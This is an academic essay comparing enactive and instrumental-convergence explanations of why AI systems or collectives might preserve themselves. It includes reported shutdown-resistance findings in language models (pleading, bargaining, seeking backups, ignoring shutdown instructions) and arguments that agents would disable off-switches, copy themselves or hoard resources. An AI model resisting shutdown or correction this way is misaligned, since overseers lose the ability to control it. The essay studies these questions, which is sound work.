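# Two explanations of self-preservation in AI collectives: the need for self-maintenance and instrumental convergence

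## What does it mean for an AI collective to preserve itself?

In writing about artificial intelligence, self-preservation is behavior by which a system keeps itself running when something threatens to stop it. Most of that writing concerns single systems, but developers also run AI models in groups. The members of a group divide up a task, pass messages and restart one another after a crash, and the group can outlast any of them. If such a group resisted being taken apart, it might do so because it needs to keep itself going or because it has a job to finish.

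The theories behind these answers developed in different fields. Few published works compare them directly, so a large part of the comparison has to rely on inference from texts that discuss only one of them.

The enactive account is the view that norms, including the norm to survive, arise from a system's need to keep itself going. It starts from living things. A bacterium takes in food, rebuilds its membrane and swims away from poisons, and if all this stops, it falls apart. Because its existence depends on what it does, some of what it does goes well for it and some goes badly, without a designer or onlooker having to decide which. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, conclude that an organism has a basic purpose of its own, which is to maintain its identity. An AI collective that needed to keep itself going in this way would resist dismantling because of the kind of system it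 is, whatever job anyone had given it.

On the instrumental account, a system preserves itself because survival helps it reach some other goal, and it need not value survival for its own sake. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a program whose goal is to play good chess. It plays no chess once it is off, so it should try to stay on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, grants that designers could build an agent that places no value on its own survival for its own sake, but argues that under a fairly wide range of conditions it would still care somewhat about surviving in order to get other things done. A collective with a task would then resist dismantling because dismantling would interfere with the task. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim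 that survival would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goals from the claim that the agent will therefore pursue survival, since the first could be true without the second.

### Where the accounts come from

The philosopher Hans Jonas made metabolism the defining feature of life. Matter constantly passes through an organism, and the organism remains the same one only through that exchange. In Weber and Varela's translation, Jonas wrote that organisms "only exist because of what they are doing".

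In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described much the same thing more technically. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they call a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes make the components that keep those processes running and that mark the system off as a unit. A cell is autopoietic, but a car isn't, because factories make its parts and driving it makes none.

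Maturana and Varela, who developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, call living systems "purposeless" and treat all talk of aims as part of the observer's description. Some thirty years later, Varela took the opposite view in a paper with Weber, which combined autopoiesis with Jonas's philosophy and treated self-production as already a kind of self-affirmation. So one can accept the theory of self-production, as its inventors did, and still deny that any norms follow from it. The word "enactive" comes from enactivism, an approach to cognition that grew out of Varela's work.

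In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde made the enactive account less dependent on biology. They argue that the self-sustaining processes could be chemical reactions, but also patterns of brain activity or social habits. If only metabolism counted, no present AI system could qualify, and the account would not apply to AI collectives.

The instrumental account has a shorter history. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, lists several "drives" of advanced AI systems, including self-protection, and defines these as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom kept the idea but avoided the word "drive" because he thought it suggested a felt urge. He notes that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them helps people with most other things they want. He uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the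 thesis that a few means, including survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals.

### Agents, goals and norms

The two sides define "agent" differently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal or the machinery pursuing it. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' stricter definition, an agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is a source of activity in them, and regulates that activity by norms that come from its own organization. A chess robot is an agent in Omohundro's sense but probably not in the stricter one, since its builders decide both where the robot ends and what counts as playing well.

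A norm is a standard by which a system's behavior can succeed or fail. A bacterium has norms because it can fail to recover from a disturbance, whereas a planet has none because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for the simplest agents. This works in their paper, but a comparison with the instrumental account has to separate the two, because things might go well or badly for a system that pursues nothing. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Survival is a norm on the enactive account and an instrumental goal on the instrumental one.

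Self-maintenance is when a system produces or repairs the conditions it needs to keep existing. Finding it in a system does not show which of the two explanations applies. A delivery robot that recharges its battery maintains itself in this sense, but it may do so only because it can't deliver parcels with a flat battery.

An AI collective is a group of interacting AI systems considered as a unit, whether or not that unit is itself an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a "workplace" made up of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp. The grouping is useful to whoever works there, but nothing in the objects themselves holds them together as one system. A dozen AI agents might be a unit only in this sense. The instrumental account also cannot assume that a group acts as one. Omohundro observes that a system of many parts often behaves irrationally as a whole because its parts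 are each rational but in conflict.

### Resistance and its causes

Shutdown resistance is behavior that prevents or delays a system's shutdown, whatever its cause. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes such behavior in language models in detail. A model counts as resisting if it pleads or bargains for its continued operation, tries to put off the decision, asks for a backup copy of itself or enlists the user to argue on its behalf. A model that accepts the news, helps with the handover and says goodbye is not resisting. An observer can identify all of this from a transcript without knowing why the model acted as it did, and even a stated wish to keep running counts only as something the model wrote.

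The same transcript can therefore fit several explanations. A model may block a shutdown to keep itself in existence, to finish its task, or because it misread which of two instructions took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes shutdown resistance by the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to complete the task, and the resistance vanished once the prompt gave shutdown priority. But Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that claims about agency are much weaker when they rest on behavior alone than when they rest on a study of the mechanism behind it, and the same seems true of claims about self-preservation.

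### A translation service with twelve members

A hypothetical group of twelve AI agents runs a translation service. Customers pay 100 credits a day, and the agents' computing costs 90. The service has 200 credits in reserve. When an agent fails, the others restart or replace it. The hosting company deletes the service if the reserve reaches zero.

The service has a margin of ten credits a day and has to keep working to survive. If income fell to 80 credits, it would lose ten a day and last twenty days. If income stopped altogether, it would have 20 credits left after two days and would be gone on the third. Suppose it resists a shutdown. Its daily work fits either explanation equally well, because translating is its job and also pays for its survival. The same is true of any group that pays for its survival by doing its job.

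To dismantle a collective is to end it by stopping its members, cutting the links between them, or both. For the translation service that is still too vague, because someone might use the word for any of five things, and some of them may not end the service at all:

1. Stopping one member. The host shuts down a single agent and the other eleven go on. Since the service restarts failed members as a matter of routine, it may simply start a replacement, which from outside looks like shutdown resistance. It may also look like peer-preservation, the name for behavior by which one AI model prevents the shutdown of another.
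2. Replacing every member while keeping their relations. The host swaps the agents for new ones, one at a time, until none of the original twelve is left. Each newcomer takes over its predecessor's place in the division of labor.
3. Cutting the links while all members keep running. Twelve agents still translate, but none can send another a message, check its work or restart it.
4. Ending the task. The owner withdraws the job. The agents still run and can still reach one another, but they have nothing to translate and no income, so unless they find other work the host deletes them on the third day.
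5. Pausing everything with the option to restore it. The host saves the state of every agent and stops them all. If it stops billing as well, the reserve stays at 200.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* uses one description of resistance for deletion, replacement and pausing. That may be fine for a single chatbot, but for a collective it groups together cases in which different things survive. Jonas saw this difficulty for organisms. In a passage that Weber and Varela quote, he objects that survival alone cannot be the measure of life, since one has to ask "duration of what?"

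Maturana and Varela argue that a living system's identity lies in its organization, meaning the relations among the processes that produce it, and that its components can be replaced indefinitely. They do not discuss software services, but if the translation service has this kind of organization at all, it would survive the replacement of all twelve agents. It would not survive if the links between them were cut, even if every agent kept running.

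Bostrom argues that a software agent that can make exact duplicates of itself need not care much about any one implementation, and that in a population of such agents, continuity of goals might be a key part of survival. By that standard too, the twelve agents are replaceable, provided that the newcomers have the same goals. Cutting the links matters only to the extent that twelve separate agents translate less well than a team. The serious loss would be a change of goal. "Ending the task" may or may not involve one, since the owner might leave the agents with a goal they can no longer pursue or give them a different one.

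It is hard to say whether a collective survives being paused. Barandiaran and colleagues call a frozen snapshot of an autonomous system "a picture of a dead organization", because such a system consists of processes and a snapshot contains none. Read literally, this means that a pause ends the collective and a restart creates another just like it. This makes sense for a cell, whose state nobody can save to a disk. But the translation service could restart after a week with every message and credit in place, and its customers would consider it the same service.

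## How can the need to keep going give a system norms of its own?

When customers treat a restarted translation service as the same service, its identity comes from them. Jonas thought this held for artifacts in general. A clock remains the same clock because people remember it and count it as the same. He could not explain organisms this way, because the people who remember the clock are organisms too, and their identity also needs explaining. He concluded that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject", in a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote.

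Keeping that identity takes work. A stone lasts as long as nothing breaks it up, but for an organism there is always, in Jonas's words, "something which has to be done in order to stay on at all". This requirement is a norm that the organism can fail to meet, and if it fails, it dies.

Put in steps, the enactive argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism exists only while certain processes go on.
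2. Those processes go on only because the organism itself keeps them going.
3. So some of what it does, and some of what happens to it, helps it continue, and some of it does the opposite.
4. So there is a standard by which things go well or badly for the organism, and its own organization sets that standard.
5. An organism that regulates itself by this standard has a point of view, from which things around it are good or bad.

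Few people would dispute the biology in steps 1 to 3. Most of the disagreement is about steps 4 and 5. Step 4 turns a fact about what keeps an organism alive into a standard that the organism can meet or fail to meet, and step 5 turns that standard into a point of view.

### From self-production to a point of view

An autopoietic system both produces itself and marks itself off as a unit, and in a cell these two processes depend on each other. Metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and without the membrane the molecules that carry out metabolism would drift apart. A crystal growing in a salt solution has a definite shape and may last for centuries, but it is not autopoietic, because nothing in it regenerates its parts once they have formed.

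Weber and Varela argued that this circular arrangement gives a system a point of view. If a system produces itself, its surroundings matter to it insofar as they help or hinder that production. The philosopher Evan Thompson illustrates the idea with bacteria, in a passage that Villalobos and Ward (2015) quote and criticize in *Living Systems*. The bacteria tumble about until they happen to face a direction in which sucrose gets more concentrated, and then they swim forward. Sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. On Thompson's view, the bacterium's world therefore has a significance that a purely chemical description would leave out.

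### Falling off a cliff

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who did much to develop the enactive approach, argued in 2005 that self-production alone cannot explain why some conditions are better or worse for a living system. A system either has the autopoietic organization or lacks it, with no degrees in between. Suppose someone falls off a cliff. Their cells go on metabolizing all the way down, so by the standard of self-production nothing goes wrong until impact, and by then there is no longer anyone for whom things could go wrong. By the same standard, a bacterium heading for more sugar is no better off than one heading for less, provided that both are alive.

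Di Paolo kept the theory of autopoiesis and added another property, adaptivity. He started from the viability set, the range of states and disturbances a system can undergo without losing its organization. An adaptive system can do two things, at least in some circumstances, when it comes close enough to the edge of this set:

- It distinguishes tendencies that lead toward the edge from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on the difference.
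- By doing so, it turns tendencies toward the edge into tendencies away from it, or weakens them enough that it does not go over.

The rescue has to result from the system's own discrimination between conditions. A gust of wind that blows a falling climber back onto the ledge doesn't meet this requirement, because the climber was saved by luck.

Adaptivity makes the norm a matter of degree. A system can be close to the limit of what it can survive or far from it, and can approach it quickly or slowly. These differences can make its situation better or worse while it is still alive. Falling is bad for the climber from the start because she can tell that she is falling and grab at the rope. This view also explains how an organism that is hungry or ill can be alive but not doing well.

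### When the translation service loses income

Suppose the translation service's income falls from 100 credits a day to 70, while its costs stay at 90. Its reserve of 200 credits then shrinks by 20 a day and runs out in ten days. In general, when daily costs c exceed daily income y, a reserve of R credits lasts R / (c − y) days. The viability set in this simple case contains every state with a reserve above zero.

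By the all-or-nothing standard, the service is fine until it fails on the tenth day. For an adaptive service, the ninth day would be worse than the second, and an income of 70 credits a day would be worse than one of 85, at which the reserve would last 40 days. Suppose the service detects the trend after four days, with 120 credits left. Suppose also that its twelve agents cost the same, 7.5 credits a day each, and that nine can handle the remaining work. By stopping three agents, the service cuts its costs to 67.5 credits a day, and its reserve begins to grow by 2.5 credits a day instead of shrinking toward zero.

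A service could also survive by being merely robust. With a reserve of 2,000 credits and no ability to respond to anything, it would last 100 days at an income of 70, and would have 1,400 credits left after a thirty-day slump. The adaptive service ends the same slump with 185. Both survive, but only the adaptive service does anything that could count as following a norm, because the robust one would behave in exactly the same way in a slump long enough to shut it down.

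McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, draw a related distinction for models of cells. They call a state transiently viable if the cell is alive but on a course that ends in death, and asymptotically viable if its course leads to a condition in which it can stay alive. A yeast cell that has glucose but none of the other nutrients it needs for growth is transiently viable. The translation service was also transiently viable between the fall in its income and the day it stopped three agents.

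McShaffrey and colleagues also distinguish extrinsic limits, which a modeler imposes, from intrinsic limits, which arise because the processes that regenerate a system break down. The service's limit looks extrinsic, because the hosting company decided that a reserve of zero means deletion and could change the figure to minus 500 tomorrow. Money stands in for food here, and it may be a poor substitute for judging whether collectives can meet the enactive conditions for agency. The rule's source alone does not settle that question. Biologists also use extrinsic limits in most of their models of cells, because nobody can yet derive a cell's limits from its chemistry, but real cells still have intrinsic limits.

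### Precariousness and a pattern on a grid

A system can act to avoid breaking down only if it is able to break down. Enactivists trace this vulnerability to precariousness, the condition of a system whose processes would run down without the activity of the whole they form. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate each with a glider in the Game of Life.

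Mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The rules cover only single cells and their neighbors, so they don't guarantee that a glider will continue to exist.

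Systemic fragility is the possibility that the whole will disintegrate. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul explain in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* that it requires an individual that emerges from some underlying medium and can decay back into it. A glider that runs into another pattern, for example, can break up into scattered cells while the grid continues as before. A video-game character with a health bar lacks this fragility, because the program stipulates that the character exists and removes it when the bar is empty.

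In processual fragility, the parts of a system cannot keep going without one another. Beer and colleagues traced these dependencies in a glider and found 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Each process takes a small patch of cells and produces the next state of the cell in the middle. All but 32 of the processes help to produce others in the network, and those 32 belong to "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves.

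A living cell is thermodynamically fragile because it keeps its form only while energy flows through it, and drifts toward equilibrium when the flow stops. The Game of Life has no matter or energy, so the glider is only an analogy for this kind of fragility. The nearest thing to decay on the grid is that an "on" cell with too few "on" neighbors goes off at the next step.

For each type of fragility, Beer and Di Paolo ask which aspects of a system its definition guarantees and which emerge. Only the emergent aspects can fall apart if they are not maintained. The same question applies to any software system, since programmers can guarantee many aspects in advance.

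A glider is precarious but not adaptive. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sorts the disturbances a glider can meet into those that destroy it and those that don't, with no degrees in between. A glider is also easy to destroy. Beer and colleagues considered every possible arrangement of the 78 cells in and around a glider. About 144 quadrillion of these arrangements contain a glider at the center, and the glider survives the next step in only about one in 786 of them.

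The glider's survival depends partly on an outer ring of cells that cannot affect it yet, so it cannot detect the edge of its own viability set. Beer and colleagues use this to qualify Di Paolo's account, on which an adaptive system distinguishes between approaching the edge and moving away from it. In their view, the system can respond to something that usually accompanies danger instead of detecting the edge itself, although this may make its behavior more fragile. The translation service, for example, might track the number of orders but never check its reserve. It would then miss the danger if customers kept ordering but stopped paying.

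Some artificial systems are more like organisms than the glider is. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* examines growing neural cellular automata, grids whose cells all run the same small neural network and together grow a shape and repair it after damage. The shape keeps fluctuating slightly even when it is intact. When the researchers suppressed small updates associated with these fluctuations, the shape recovered less well from damage, so its stability depends on continued activity. But the system's makers trained the network to grow that particular shape, so it is unclear whether the standard for a successful repair is the system's own or theirs.

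### Three conditions for agency

The strict definition of agency that Barandiaran and colleagues propose draws on these ideas. They call its three conditions individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

A system meets the condition of individuality if every process in it depends on at least one other process in the system, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down on its own. Processes that affect the system without depending on it in this way belong to the environment.

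Interactional asymmetry, the condition that the system is a source of activity, turns out to be hard to define. Energy is an unreliable guide, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and is still flying somewhere. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it look much the same in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, which they call modulation. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which they interact. Each of them changes in a way that depends on both:

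dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

These two equations are symmetrical. The asymmetry comes from a third, which holds only for some interval of time T:

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

During that interval, the system's own state changes some of the conditions of the interaction. A cliff diver does this when she pushes off with her leg muscles, after which gravity determines nearly all of her motion.

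Normativity then requires that this modulation follow the system's own norms. Barandiaran and colleagues test the three conditions on five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Does it act as an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
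| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers in the last column concern one interaction at a time. A person with a tremor is an agent in most of what she does, but no norm of hers applies to the tremor. Passive osmosis may benefit a cell, but the cell's organization does not drive the flow across the membrane. The kitten has a norm because it can survive only within a certain range of temperatures. The interaction satisfies that norm, but the mother does the regulating. Likewise, a translation service whose owner topped up the reserve whenever it ran low would be in the kitten's position.

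Barandiaran and colleagues also require the regulation to come from the system as a whole, though they admit this requirement is difficult to spell out. A subsystem that applies a fixed rule, whatever state the rest is in, acts on the system like an outside constraint. Suppose one of the twelve translation agents is a bookkeeper with an instruction to stop three others whenever income drops below 80. The service would then appear to meet Di Paolo's description of adaptivity, but on the stricter view the norm would belong to whoever wrote the instruction.

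### Circles, arrows and candles

Villalobos and Ward accept that an organism's activity is circular but deny that this makes it purposeful. What a bacterium senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses, so an observer could say that the loop starts with either one. Villalobos and Ward contrast an arrow, which has a starting point and a target, with a circle, which has neither. If the bacterium's activity runs in a circle through the sugar solution and back, the sugar is just one part of that circle, and nothing in the loop makes it the goal of the other parts. Maturana went further and held that a living system, considered as a closed system, cannot tell inside from outside.

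Enactivists can point out that the bacterium interacts with sugar in particular because of how its body works. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame needs oxygen and gets nothing from argon, yet nobody concludes that the flame values oxygen. Similarly, the water in a mug of tea doesn't prefer the leaves to the bag just because it takes up material only from the leaves.

This is a good objection to any argument that goes straight from circular organization to purpose. It does less damage to Di Paolo's corrected account, and the two sides are closer than they seem, because he had already concluded that autopoiesis alone was not enough. Villalobos and Ward choose not to discuss adaptivity, and they allow that enactivists might justify talk of purpose on other grounds. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) consider the label "autopoietic enactivism" potentially misleading, because the key developments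 in enactive theory extend the original theory of autopoiesis and perhaps depart from it.

Adaptivity also distinguishes living systems from a candle flame. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) takes up the philosopher Mark Bickhard's distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance. A flame's self-maintenance is simple because it sustains its own combustion but cannot change what it does to reach better conditions. A bacterium's is recursive because it changes how it maintains itself as its circumstances change, switching between swimming and tumbling when it senses a change in the gradient. *Pregnant Agencies* similarly argues that everything far from equilibrium tends to run down, but only living systems actively counteract this. They can never finish doing so, because producing themselves conflicts with keeping themselves distinct from their surroundings. A cell would starve if it sealed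 itself off, but it would dissolve into its surroundings if it let everything in.

A thermostat also switches between ways of working, yet nobody thinks it has purposes. Enactivists can answer that a thermostat would exist just as securely in a cold room, and that someone else chose the temperature. Their argument requires a system that regulates the conditions its own existence depends on. The candle does not qualify either, because it does not regulate the conditions it depends on.

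Such a system can still be described entirely in terms of cause and effect. A bacterium's receptors respond to sugar, its flagella change direction, and it survives, so a critic could ask why we should add that it ought to survive. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that norms cannot be deduced from universal laws alone. A starving bacterium obeys the laws of physics just as well as a thriving one, so whatever makes starvation a failure must lie in how bacteria are organized. That seems right, but it supports only the fairly weak claim that some outcomes count as failures for the bacterium. Weber and Varela, like Jonas, wanted the stronger claim that an organism is concerned for its own existence, which the definition of adaptivity does not establish. The weak claim may be enough for an AI collective, since a group of programs could have a standard of failure without caring about anything.

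Even the weak claim depends partly on observers. Beer and colleagues count a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organization, but they acknowledge that they could have counted a glider that re-forms immediately as a survivor. That would have moved the edge of its viability set, and so the line between success and failure. Real cells raise the same problem. According to McShaffrey and colleagues, biologists still disagree about exactly when a cell dies during necrosis, which involves metabolic collapse, swelling and finally bursting. Observers can choose only within limits, though, because no convention could make a burst cell maintain itself.

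### Norms that only prohibit

Villalobos and Ward think the enactive argument claims too much for self-maintenance, but Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, is more worried that the norms it yields are too limited. He argues that norms, as enactivists define them, are purely proscriptive. They rule out states in which the system would cease to be viable, but do not make any of the many viable states better than another. The degrees Di Paolo introduced do not help much, because they are all degrees of danger.

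Barrett objects that, on this account, an adaptive system never aims to become a new version of itself, only to return to a viable form. Any improvement along the way is luck. Di Paolo's own definition also seems to imply that whatever a system does while far from the limits of its viability isn't behavior. Barrett doubts that such a theory could account for creativity or enjoyment. Positive norms would help, but he thinks they may conflict with the enactive principle that a system's norms must come from its own organization.

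Enactivists can reply that an organism has more than one thing to keep going. Barrett himself mentions a proposal that a single organism contains several autonomous selves, and Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a habit can sustain itself much as metabolism does. A month without practice doesn't endanger a pianist's life, but it may end a habit that has sustained itself for years. Barandiaran and colleagues also deny that a threat has to be direct. A tension or imbalance can engage the whole system without putting its identity at risk, and dealing with it averts more serious threats.

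All this makes enactive norms more varied but doesn't obviously make them positive. If a habit only has to persist, it gives the pianist no reason to play better than she did last year. The same problem arises for the translation service when business is good. With twelve agents and an income of 100 credits, its reserve is growing and nothing threatens its survival. It could improve its translations, take on legal documents or carry on as before, and by the norm of keeping going, none of these would be better than the others. Better translations would matter only if customers were otherwise likely to leave, and a larger reserve only if the service could foresee another slump.

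## Why would survival serve almost any goal?

A goal would settle questions that the norm of keeping going leaves open. If the translation service aimed to translate as many documents as possible, it would have a reason to take on legal documents even in a month when nothing threatened it. It would also have a reason to stay open, because a closed service translates nothing. On the instrumental account, survival is valuable only to the extent that it serves a goal better than closing would.

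In a 2008 passage that Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, Omohundro predicts that a chess robot built without special precautions will try to stay on, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". In his view, nobody has to program this behavior, because it follows from having a goal at all. In 2012, Bostrom generalized the claim into the thesis of instrumental convergence, from which he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue survival.

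The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the passage, which Cannon quotes in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, a robot with the objective of fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent robot would disable its off-switch. Russell thinks the same holds for curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, so designers don't need to build self-preservation in.

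Russell's argument gives a coffee-fetching robot a reason to avoid being switched off only until it delivers the coffee. A machine that calculates pi always has more digits to compute, so its reason to stay on never ends. A translation service with a steady flow of customers is in much the same position.

Survival does not serve some goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to end its own existence. He also imagines one that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. This agent has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology first, since that would delay the delivery.

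### From useful to likely

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument into three steps:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
2. So agents with these goals are likely to pursue self-preservation in these situations.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

The first step could be true even if the second is false. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take more time than he thinks the money is worth and he might well fail.

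Something that serves one goal can also conflict with an agent's other goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad writes that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. The money would be useful, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore thinks the argument should begin with everything an agent wants, weighted by how much it wants each thing. This makes the first step harder to establish, because an agent's goals might include respecting human preferences, which can conflict with its survival.

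Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The instrumental account of a collective's resistance needs a much weaker claim, since a translation service that ignored a closure notice for a week would be resisting shutdown without causing a catastrophe. Thorstad allows that experiments give some support to the view that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations.

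### Counting outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns "a wide range of goals" into something one can count. It describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues then ask how many reward functions would make a given action optimal.

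A toy choice shows the idea. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three, and that the agent remains for good in whichever outcome it picks. Draw the four values independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the four values has the same chance of being the highest, so shutdown is best one time in four. If staying on offers nine outcomes, shutdown is best one time in ten. With n outcomes from staying on,

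P(shutdown is best) = 1 / (n + 1)

The agent in this example has no fear of shutdown. Shutdown usually loses because it is one outcome competing against several.

The theorems count rearrangements of rewards, so they don't require a random draw. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the highest number on shutdown, and the other 18 favor staying on. Turner and colleagues write that "most reward functions" favor something when, for any reward function, at least as many reshufflings of its values among the states favor it as oppose it. For a small environment much like the toy choice, they proved that at least half of the reshufflings favor avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three-quarters, which matches the 18 out of 24.

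In a larger environment, the share of goals that favor survival can be much higher. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who avoids the ghosts can still reach thousands of outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately. Most of the possible reward functions have nothing to do with the game's scoring.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state. Roughly, it is how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

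POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onward, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that offers a choice of three permanent outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

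"Power" in this sense is only the ability to get what one wants. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

The advantage of staying on also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Suppose an agent that stays on must pass through a hallway before it can reach any of the three outcomes. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare shutdown with the hallway, and it would be equally likely to prefer either one.

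### Survival without control

In the toy choice, an agent that stays on picks its favorite of three outcomes. Suppose instead that chance picks the outcome, each with probability one-third. Staying on is then worth the average of the three values. If the distribution of values is symmetric, shutdown beats that average half the time, so staying on no longer has any advantage. Staying on was attractive because it gave the agent control over what happens next, and an agent can lose that control while it is still running, as well as by shutting down.

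Gallow's results fit this. He imagines an agent whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. He assumes that no outcome is likely to please the agent more than any other, that the spread of values is symmetric, and that knowing how much the agent likes some outcomes gives no information about the rest. In a one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If its only options are to shut down or to carry on in some fixed way, it has a 50% chance of preferring survival.

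When the agent has more options, or faces a series of decisions, Gallow finds that it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that give it more choices later, preserve its present desires, or leave less to chance. He finds no bias toward survival itself, although acts that keep an agent alive may also give it more choices later.

The bias against leaving things to chance may even favor shutdown. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each result, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain result scores 1, and an act with four equally likely results scores 1/2. An act with a high score has a more variable value to the agent, so among three or more acts it is more often the best (and more often the worst). Gallow notes that if an agent is very new and disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it.

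A defender of Bostrom could object that one-off decisions leave out the main reason to survive, which is to be better able to act later. This is a fair objection to the even odds, but less so to Gallow's work as a whole, since he finds the bias toward later choices by analyzing sequences of decisions. In his replies to readers of *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, Gallow asks anyone who rejects his way of spreading probabilities over desires to propose a better one, which is hard to do without knowing how an AI system gets its goals.

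### Random goals and trained goals

Developers do not pick a system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some reshufflings of it are more likely than others. Their theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite environments, and the policies learned for complicated tasks are rarely optimal. Gallow considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something random, but he sets it aside.

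Thorstad gives this point much more weight. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap these numbers on paper doesn't show that he could easily have become a person who enjoys robbing old ladies. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to reassign the values so that a crime ranks highest, without making him much more likely to commit one. Likewise, an agent that learned from reasonably good training to value shutdown above harming people did not end up with those values merely by luck.

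He also objects that the theorems can be used against their intended conclusion. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If nine of the toy choice's twelve outcomes were in Dreamland, the best outcome would be there three times in four. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland, and the shutdown problem would be easy to solve. If this sounds absurd, it is probably because an intelligent agent would consider all the ways of counting sheep about equally good. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown relied on that number.

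Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the power-seeking results to trained agents. They assume that an agent ends up with some reward function that makes it behave optimally in the states it visited during training, and that all such functions are equally likely. Training then places no limits on the values of states the agent has never visited. If one of these functions favors shutdown in a new situation, swapping the value of shutdown with that of another new state to which the agent can keep returning produces a function that fits the training just as well but no longer favors shutdown, provided the agent is patient enough. The more such states there are, the less likely shutdown becomes.

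Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. He is right that current AI systems carry over much of what they learn to new cases. He also accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests, in which case the systems might have less to carry over.

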